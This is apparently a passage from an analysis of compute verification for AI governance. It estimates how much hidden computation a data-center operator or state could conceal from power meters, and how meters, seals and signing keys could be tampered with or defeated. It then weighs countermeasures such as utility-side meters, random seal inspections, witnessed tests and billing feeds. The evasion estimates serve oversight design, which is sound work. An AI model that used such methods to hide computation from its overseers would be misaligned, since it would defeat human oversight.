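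h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + slack

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The slack is energy the operator saves on overhead such as fans and idle power. Suppose the declared work uses half the capacity and between 1.0 and 1.3 picojoules per operation, while hidden operations use 0.5. Ignoring slack, the operator can hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 30% of capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over, which it does here because half the time is free.

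On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of capacity, assuming every measured value was as favorable to the operator as possible at the same time. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the overseer could also rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and other restrictions applied.

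An operator that can hide 41% of its capacity from a correct meter gains little by also making the meter read 10% low. Breaking a seal is a crime and leaves evidence, whereas running the declared work efficiently is legal and leaves no such evidence. Once the overseer has reduced the share that can be hidden to about 6%, a 10% meter error becomes valuable again. Stronger checks on the computing would therefore make protecting the meter more important.

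Both papers by Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the operator can't falsify. They suggest that an overseer could retrofit power sensors to existing data centers and secure them. Installing the sensors is ordinary electrical work, but keeping a state from interfering with a meter on its own territory for years is much harder.

### What an oversight body could add

The most useful addition would be the overseer's own meter, with its own current and voltage transformers, at the utility's end of the line. The operator would have few opportunities to interfere with it there, and it could record several readings a second. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center. At 138 kV, the transformers and their installation would probably cost a few million dollars at most, less than 0.1% of the price of the site's chips. The meter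 would still not measure on-site generation. If the state under inspection owns the utility, the meter would again be on the adversary's land.

The country would also worry about spying. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a single chip's power 1,000 times a second can leak data from its work, but that aggregated data doesn't pose the same danger. A site-level meter taking a few readings a second should therefore be acceptable. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open design and that the owner be allowed to take apart a random sample of the devices.

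The overseer's own numbered seals cost almost nothing, but somebody has to inspect them. If a scheme has ten sealed enclosures and inspectors open three at random every quarter, they have a 30% chance of choosing a particular compromised one on each visit and a 76% chance of choosing it at least once in a year. They will detect the tampering only if they can recognize the damage. A state has time to practice on copies of a seal, which is a good reason to vary the design.

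Witnessed tests would deal with false reports. An inspector would watch a technician feed the meter a known current, check the transformers' nameplates and compare the readings while the site's load rises and falls. This takes a few days of skilled work per site, and the site loses some computing if the test requires full and zero load. The test proves only that the equipment was correct that day. An operator with enough notice could undo its changes before the inspector arrived, so at least some visits would have to be unannounced, which a host country may refuse.

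A meter that signs its readings attaches a cryptographic signature that only its secret key can produce. Anyone who altered a reading on its way to the utility, or in the utility's database, would invalidate the signature. Harack and colleagues describe a related check in which a device answers cryptographic challenges every few seconds, so swapping the device would leave a gap in its responses. But a meter will sign a false reading if someone has tampered with the signals it receives. The signature also doesn't protect the multiplier in the utility's files, so the overseer needs its own record of it.

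The secret key is a weak point too. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. A state could devote far more effort to extracting the key from a meter in its possession.

The cheapest addition would probably be a read-only feed of the utility's billing readings, far-end telemetry and history of changes to the account. An overseer could use it to make comparisons that utilities don't routinely make. Texas customers own their meter data, so a regulator could require an operator to consent to sharing it as a condition of its permit, but the far-end telemetry belongs to the utility and would need a separate agreement. The feed would work well against an operator acting alone and fairly well against one with a helper in the billing department, but a state that controls the utility could choose what the feed contained.
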